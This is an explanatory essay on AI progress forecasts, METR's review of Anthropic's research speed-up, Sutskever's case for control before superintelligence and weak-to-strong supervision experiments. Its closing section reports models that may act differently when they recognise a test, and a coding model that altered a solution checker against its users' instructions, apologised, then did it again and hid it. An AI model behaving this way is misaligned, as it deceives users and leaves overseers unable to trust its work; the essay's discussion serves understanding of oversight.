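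Anthropic's August risk report gives a reason not to rely on the company's public statements alone. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered further gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

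Anthropic uses the pace of research as a warning sign, so the gap between "just under two" and 1.97 matters here, though it hardly matters for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading of Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

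Anthropic's estimates have since moved closer to METR's. Mowshowitz says the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 came later. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands under its safety policy.

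### Faster staff and faster progress

Anthropic's employees give much larger estimates than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity gains don't necessarily make the company as a whole equally more productive.

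METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report. METR found that the staff survey behind that report offered little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Even accurate answers would not translate directly into progress. If half of a researcher's work goes 12 times as fast and the other half stays at its old speed, the whole job goes only 1.85 times as fast. The slow half might consist of meetings, waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next. Similarly, if a company's engineers write code four times as fast but its reviewers work at their old pace, unreviewed code piles up.

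*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a speed-up more strictly. Under its definition, AI has sped up technical staff's labour fourfold only if their company would be indifferent between its present situation and one with no AI help but with technical staff who could do four hours' work in every hour, on all their tasks. Redwood called it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level, but the post was about Mythos, and newer models have come out since.

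Code gives a more objective measure, but it has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model he considered. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

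An eightfold increase in code could produce a much smaller gain in research. Suppose that code and other work combine multiplicatively, and that code has a weight of one third. Then eight times the code, with other work unchanged, doubles output, since 8^(1/3) is 2. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by a factor of only about 1.6. The result depends heavily on how wordy the AI's code is, which an outsider can't observe.

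The exponent *k* describes how much extra research labour speeds up progress. Suppose again that AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 times its old rate to twice that rate, a gain of about 1.7. If *k* is 0.5, AI must have multiplied the company's effective research labour by about 2.8, as it would if 70% of the research went 12 times as fast. That is a lot for tools that mainly assist people. Either the tools are already very powerful, *k* is above 0.5, or METR's estimate of the acceleration, or of AI's share in it, is too high.

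Anthropic reported in September that, by its automation index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. The company hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours, which suggests that the intern needs a lot of supervision.

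The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the work gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding it up much if the company still had to wait for people to finish the rest. It could also make everyone twice as fast without leading any of the work. The rise in the index is better evidence about the next stage than about current speed, because the model of the loop predicts that research will accelerate most when human labour is no longer a limit.

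### What could hold the loop back

An idea for a better training method is of little use until somebody has tested it, and tests need chips. A company with ten times as much research labour but the same number of chips may only have a longer queue of experiments. Epoch AI argues that if computing power and cognitive labour are complements, meaning each needs the other, acceleration through software alone stalls for lack of computing power. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, replies that the shortage might not slow a software explosion until its late stages, Tom's Hardware reports.

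The dispute is about how far good researchers can make do with fewer experiments. They might test ideas on smaller models, choose the most informative tests, stop failing runs early or write code that uses the chips better. Each of these lets thinking replace some computing power. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and only a large run can show whether it does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. AI research has elements of both, because its experiments run on computers but the biggest are slow and very expensive.

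METR expected these constraints to matter. Its staff thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because progress had depended on growing computing power and returns to research tend to diminish. They found an acceleration even though training compute had not grown any faster. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The result counts against the view that compute already holds software progress to a fixed pace. It doesn't refute Epoch AI's argument, which allows for a period of rapid progress before progress hits a limit. A larger supply of chips for experiments may also have helped, since METR's statement covers only training.

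METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, and METR has little confidence in it because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The conclusion also covers only a short period. A constraint that starts to slow progress only when research is five times as fast would not appear in the records of a company that has doubled its pace.

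AI systems' weak research judgment is another limit, and more chips would not remove it. Public models failed METR's test of designing useful evaluations, and Anthropic's models do not yet make the most important contributions to training by themselves. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest, though a tenfold speedup would still be enormous. Weak judgment is therefore stronger evidence against a runaway explosion than against several years of very fast progress.

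In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's safety reporting for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. A company that watches only for full automation might miss much of the acceleration before that point.

METR's findings only partly weaken Naam's evidence of slow progress on real research tasks at OpenAI. METR studied Anthropic, and its index favours the tidy, checkable tasks that Naam distrusts, so its result doesn't show that he is wrong about messy work. But it does weaken the inference that research will be slow because agents are unreliable. If Anthropic's gains come mostly from assistance, a researcher can let an agent try something, discard bad results, and still finish sooner. This works even when reliability is far below 80%, provided that checking the work takes much less time than doing it.

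### One speed-up or a continuing one

A doubling of pace over one year could be the early stage of a self-reinforcing loop, or it could be a single large improvement, with AI coding tools having made everybody faster and only small gains to follow. METR considers the risk of further acceleration significant, but it has about a year of data from one company, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

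Whether progress speeds up once or keeps accelerating hardly affects the dates of the next few doublings. At METR's 131-day rate, the seven doublings to a one-year horizon take 30 months from May 2026. If progress immediately became twice as fast and stayed at that rate, they would take 15 months. If the first doubling took 131 days and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, they would take 17 months. Both cases bring the one-year horizon forward from late 2028 to the second half of 2027. These illustrations may double-count some acceleration that the 131-day trend already includes.

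After that, seven more doublings would take 15 months with a single speed-up, but less than four with the continuing one. A safety team that needs six months to understand a new generation of models could partly keep up in the first case. In the second, all seven doublings would happen before the team had finished studying the generation it started with.

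## What forecasters conclude and how their dates have moved

Since April 2025 the AI Futures Project has published dates for its milestones five times, usually with its reasons, so readers can see why the dates changed. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, its two best-known forecasters had already moved their dates by decades before then. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo's answers on the forecasting site Metaculus implied a median of about 2070 for AGI. By early 2020 his median was 2050, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. Eli Lifland went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The later revisions have been smaller but have attracted much more attention.

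### A most likely year is not a median

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 during the writing, and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would probably go more slowly, though many readers took the title as a confident prediction. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance.

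The most likely year (the mode) usually comes before the median in forecasts of this kind, because an event can't happen in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

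In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described a related weakness of detailed stories. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include a dramatic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast, and some compared his old most likely year with a new median, which overstated the change. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI, the group's strict version of AGI, had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035.

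### Later dates from a better model

Most of that delay came from corrections to the group's own model. With median settings, the version behind *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder (AC). The December 2025 version gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about another. Revised parameters account for the remaining year, about seven months of which came from measured progress that was slower than the group had expected.

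The largest correction concerned diminishing returns. The old model unintentionally assumed that if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that lasted, which amounts to setting *b* to zero in the research equation. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. The forecast dates therefore moved later mostly because of corrections to the model, rather than because AI had slowed down.

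Both men adjusted the model's answer by judgement. Lifland moved his AC median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo felt that AC was less than five years away, but kept the model's median because he distrusted that feeling. He widened the range around it, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

### Earlier again in 2026

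In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from new data. METR's enlarged task set showed faster growth in time horizons, and new models stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thinks an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by six months. The lower requirement may be right, but no measurement shows how long a horizon is needed to replace a company's programmers.

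This difficulty led the group to look for other yardsticks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simple version assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

*waiting time = log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)] × doubling time*

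Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the AC milestone, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.2, the same calculation would give May 2029. That lower figure is the upper end of what METR had measured in a study it thinks was biased downward. If the excess doubled every 3.5 months, as a corrected reading of Anthropic's staff surveys implies, the date would be November 2027, but METR distrusts self-reports of this kind.

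The group's full model combined this method with time horizons and the leading company's revenue. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three gave similar dates, but he had chosen the settings for each himself. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Kokotajlo's AC median became November 2027 and Lifland's became January 2030.

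Lifland and colleagues also made their August forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some of them had assumed this and others had not thought much about it. Part of the difference between an early 2026 date and a later one may therefore come from this change in the question.

### The November forecast

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. At that time, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was as likely as not to arrive before 2029. By 10 November every author thought that, without a substantial deliberate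 slowdown, a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Several quick calculations supported the change. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste linearly gives a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how one treats uncertainty about the settings. Extending Anthropic's record of how much research its AI automates gives late 2027, and using staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

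The group also returned to its full model and kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Among these, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which implies slower growth, the median was later. Discarding simulations that don't match the evidence is a standard way to update a forecast, and it works well if the model is sound and something unlikely has happened. But the 4% may instead mean that the model was wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are wrong too. The group looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

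Economist Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings but became uneasy about what people were inferring from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, not the step from a SAR to TED-AI. People who expect late dates often think this step is the slow one, since an AI that is brilliant at AI research may still need data from fields where data are hard to collect. Nothing in METR's report should change the mind of someone who held that view in October. This objection weakens the TED-AI forecast more than the SAR forecast. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, which would weaken the SAR forecast as well.

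Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group moved its forecast in the right direction but too far. He puts the odds of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below even. On thezvi, he says that if there were no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that many people now changing their forecasts should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

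### Other forecasts

Two other insiders expect very fast change. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, personally forecasts broadly superhuman AI for the end of 2027, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates from a panel of experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. An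 expert who held both median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median date would be after 2050.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is closer to the middle. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he put AGI about ten years off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to the method as well as the date. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the progress of those models is a poor guide to when AGI will come, although another approach could still produce it.

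The figures in the table are medians unless marked otherwise. The ranges for August 2026 run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the Metaculus dates come from the site's question list of 26 July.

| Who | When stated | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | TED-AI | Not clearly defined | December 2030 |
| Lifland | January 2026 | TED-AI | Not clearly defined | January 2035 |
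| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AC | As fast as feasible | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Halstead | August 2026 | AC | As fast as feasible | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
| Lifland | August 2026 | AC | As fast as feasible | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
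| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | – | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lin | 2026 | Broadly superhuman AI | – | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | – | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | – | October 2032 |
| Karpathy | Undated | AGI | – | About ten years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
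| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | – | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | – | 2116 |

### Why the dates are so far apart

Some of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different milestones. Metaculus forecasters expect two kinds of "general" AI to arrive four years apart. The 69-year gap between the AI Impacts answers is harder to explain this way, because a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do their jobs. The AI Futures Project notes that the survey's results also depended heavily on whether the questioner named a year and asked for a probability, or the reverse. This suggests that many respondents had no settled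 view.

Definitions explain less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to match the top experts, while the institute's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile. The institute requires this in every non-physical occupation and the AI Futures Project allows a few exceptions, but those exceptions seem unlikely to explain a gap of two decades.

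The conditions each forecast assumes matter more. A forecast that assumes the fastest feasible progress leaves out regulation and voluntary pauses. The institute's panel had to allow for both, as well as for wars or a collapse in investment. If a government began a ten-year halt on frontier AI in 2027, the panel's forecast would have to include the delay, but the AI Futures Project's forecast would no longer apply.

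Forecasters disagree most about the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. It then asked how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would become three times as fast. The median answer was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Kokotajlo would probably expect AI that capable to speed up research dramatically. Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2027 can therefore still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive.

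Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas side with the sceptics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they estimated an economic model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find. Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems recently went from very weak to extraordinarily good in a few years. But the comparison is weaker for the large, slow experiments that AI research also needs.

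The age of the forecasts also matters. The AI Impacts respondents answered in 2023, before the models that now work as coding agents existed. Even the institute's panel and the Metaculus figures predate METR's report on Anthropic, which moved Lifland's SAR median from about 2030 to 2027. The experts might have changed their forecasts much less, given their doubts about the loop, but they answered in the spring, before the autumn's evidence was available.

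Forecasters are not a random sample either. AI companies benefit when investors and recruits think AGI is close. People often join forecasting groups or take jobs in AI safety because they already expect AGI soon. Lifland used to discount the opinions of people in the field for this reason. He later wrote that his own median fell in 2024 from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Members of the group also defer to each other on particular estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters. A career spent on other methods could similarly bias a sceptic.

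### The forecasting record

Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2022 Lifland admitted that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's results on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and he shortened his median AGI timeline by ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Tom Davidson's model of AI automation originally gave 2040 for AGI, but it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the actual growth in computing power and algorithms.

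People who expect fast progress have done better at forecasting benchmarks, though some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined predictions by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40% against an actual 40.7%). It was too low for a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (88% against 80.9%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. But they expected public concern about AI to grow much more than it did.

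Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores no better than those who expected such machines later. A planner therefore can't use a forecaster's good record over one year to decide whether to believe 2030 or 2050. People with either date may predict the same scores but disagree about what those scores mean for real work.

Near dates have failed too. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that he and others who reasoned from the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good record. The others include Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who has long given even odds by 2028. Their dates look more reasonable now than they did to most people at the time, but only Moravec's first date has passed, and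 that prediction was wrong.

Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts that prediction in testable terms and forecasts that events will clearly refute it by mid-2027.

The record of *AI 2027* is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August the group raised this to between 70 and 90%. AI's help with research was far below the average. The blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the group's own February estimate, it had reached only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. A reply printed there adds that revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, has since overtaken it. By November the group thought that AI was speeding up progress enough to put reality five months ahead of the scenario.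 Some of that change is real progress, but it also shows how poorly anyone had been able to measure AI's help with research, on which the forecast most depends.

### Planning with such a spread

Nobody has a record of predicting superintelligence, so a planner can't settle these disputes by choosing the forecaster with the best record. She can instead give each view some weight. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Lifland and colleagues' view is right, takes their probability of TED-AI before 2028 to be 50%, and assumes the probability is zero on every other view. Her overall probability is still about 17%, before allowing for a deliberate slowdown.

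The same forecasts give distant dates a lot of weight. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that not even an AC would arrive before October 2070, assuming nobody slowed development. The institute's median expert gave a 20% chance that the panel would not recognise AGI this century. Averaging these forecasts into one date, say 2038, would discard the most useful information, which is the range of possible dates. Work due to finish in 2038 would come too late if the early dates proved right, and a programme that spent all its money by 2030 would have nothing left if the experts turned out to be right.

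## Why control would have to exist before the system does

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, has argued since 2023 that people need to know how to control a superintelligent system before they build one. If a company could safely build the system first and work out how to control it afterwards, it would matter much less whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2050. Sutskever has since changed his mind about how much people can learn by releasing weaker systems first, which is also the point on which his critics disagree with him most.

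### Sutskever's case and how it changed

*Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* (2023) transcribes a July 2023 interview in which Sutskever said that people could reasonably worry about the chatbots of the day, but that his own concern was AI perhaps a decade ahead. He thought the danger would come from its sheer power. He compared alignment with nuclear safety, where designers must ensure that a reactor won't melt down even if an earthquake strikes or somebody drives a truck into it. The comparison suits his argument because a containment building has to be in place before a meltdown begins.

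He didn't think alignment would be enough. People might use an aligned superintelligence against each other, though he hoped the system would help them avoid this. Even a good arrangement might not last, because competition keeps changing organisations and ideas. He suggested people might one day cope with that by becoming part AI.

"Introducing Superalignment", which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote for OpenAI in July 2023, bases its case mainly on the difficulty of supervising systems smarter than people. A footnote adds that developers also assume models will generalise well in use and will be unable to detect and undermine supervision during training, and that these assumptions could fail too. If either did, a model could look fine throughout its training and cause trouble only later.

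MIT Technology Review's *Rogue superintelligence and merging with machines* reported in October 2023 that Sutskever's new priority was preventing a rogue superintelligence rather than building the next GPT model. He spoke of AGI as certain to come, whether OpenAI or someone else built it. He said that whenever deep learning hit an obstacle, researchers found a way around it within six months or a year.

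Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, the company had one goal and one product, and planned to advance capability and safety together and "scale in peace". Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* describes its purpose as building a safe superintelligence that no commercial interest could compromise. SSI would skip the usual series of weaker products and go straight for superintelligence, a plan that became known as the "straight shot".

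In November 2025, Patel asked in *Ilya Sutskever* whether that was still the plan, and Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked being outside what he called the rat race, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine systems very different from those they know. He thought seeing powerful AI would persuade people far more than reading an essay about it. He predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, competitors would start working together on it, and governments would want to act.

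He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He imagined the first superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and has to learn each job by doing it, so some trial and error would happen after deployment. He still thought control should come first. He wanted the first real superintelligence to be aligned and to care about sentient life, and some cap on the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how to impose one.

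Sutskever's predicted dates moved later over the same period. In July 2023 he and Leike thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. That December OpenAI wrote that it could come within ten years, according to Gizmodo's *Ilya Sutskever’s Team at OpenAI Built Tools to Control a Superhuman AI*. By November 2025 Sutskever guessed that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2045. He expected the methods then in use to improve for a while and then peter out, because models generalise much worse than people. He said this before the acceleration of 2026.

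Sutskever also wondered whether a model's fragile grasp of human values is another case of poor generalisation. This complicates his own argument because, if so, the discovery that makes superintelligence possible may also make it easier to align, and nobody could finish the safety work before making that discovery.

SSI may be under commercial pressure too. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in August 2026 that the company had raised $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia, and that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to move towards a product. One of them announced that SSI's first model was days away.

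### Supervising work that people cannot judge

To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers first ask people to choose the better answer from each of many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well as long as people can recognise a good answer. But if a superhuman assistant wrote a million lines of complicated code, the people rating it couldn't tell whether the code was safe to run, or whether the assistant was answering their questions about it honestly. They would reward code that looked right, so the assistant could learn to produce convincing code instead of good code.

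Nobody can test this directly without a superhuman model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes.
2. They trained the large model, the student, on those flawed labels.
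3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best result it could reach (the ceiling).

They then calculated how much of the difference between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had made up:

*performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)*

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the bad labels did no harm. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest.

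| Task | Gap recovered by simple training on the weak labels | Effect of extra techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About half, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80%, when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Better results from a chain of models of increasing size |
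| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | No gain from a chain of models, some from additional training without labels |

Student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, even though a model that learns from a weaker one might have simply copied its errors. But the results were worst on the third task, which developers use to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and they presented their methods as proof that progress was possible, not as something to deploy.

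The students did copy some errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference task. However, the researchers could identify that moment only by checking the correct answers, which nobody would have for work beyond human ability. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones.

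The experiment may have been easier than the real problem in two ways. GPT-4 probably hadn't learned much about how a small model makes mistakes, while a superhuman system will know a great deal about how people think, so it could easily learn to say whatever a person would have said. GPT-4 had also read plenty of human-level work during its original training, but no existing text shows superhuman performance, so that kind of knowledge may be harder to draw out of a model.

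A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), supports both the hope and the caution. It traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and to what the student is trained to optimise. The supervisor has to generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that when it is 80% confident it is right about 80% of the time. The student has to stop before it fits the labels too closely. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves that under certain assumptions

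*student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them*

A student that only copies its supervisor never disagrees with it, so the formula predicts no improvement. When the assumptions fail, a student may also disagree because it has learned something wrong. The need for calibration is a problem for human supervisors, who would have to know which of their judgments about superhuman work they could trust.

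Optimists reply that checking work is often easier than doing it, and that people supervising a superintelligence can ask AI systems to criticise each other's answers (an approach called scalable oversight). People could also align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align the next one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this on chess. They passed the labels through two models of intermediate size before training the largest, and recovered more of the gap. The chain helped only a little on language tasks, and not at all in predicting people's preferences, where students did badly even when their supervisors were nearly as capable. Small steps therefore seem to work when the size of the gap is the problem, which it didn't appear to be for preferences.

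Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a method that works at every level below that point may still fail above it. Paul Christiano thinks that training from human feedback "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He thinks the chance that his own organisation will find an alternative is closer to 10% than to 50%. These are expert judgments, and the experimental evidence behind them is more limited. The best-known experiment dates from 2023, and its strongest student model was GPT-4.

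### Passing tests for the wrong reasons

A developer can see what a model does in a test, but usually not why. If a model can recognise a test, it can follow the rules there and break them when nobody is looking, and it will get the same score as a model that always follows them. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* reports that Sutskever hinted in a speech at the University of Toronto that a superintelligent AI might not be honest about its intentions.

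The better models become at recognising tests, the less a developer learns when they pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would misbehave if it could do so undetected. If such a model revealed itself in half of all tests, five clean results would reduce the probability to about 0.35%. If it could always tell when it was being tested, any number of clean results would leave the probability at 10%.

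Some models already do things their users have told them not to do. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described users who told a coding model to solve a problem instead of altering the program that checked the solution. The model apologised, then altered the checker again and hid what it had done. Soares takes this as a sign that the model in some sense knows what its users want and does something else. A less sinister possibility is that training gave the model a strong habit of making checks succeed and another of apologising, without any plan connecting the two. But the habit of making checks succeed would still be dangerous in a more powerful system.

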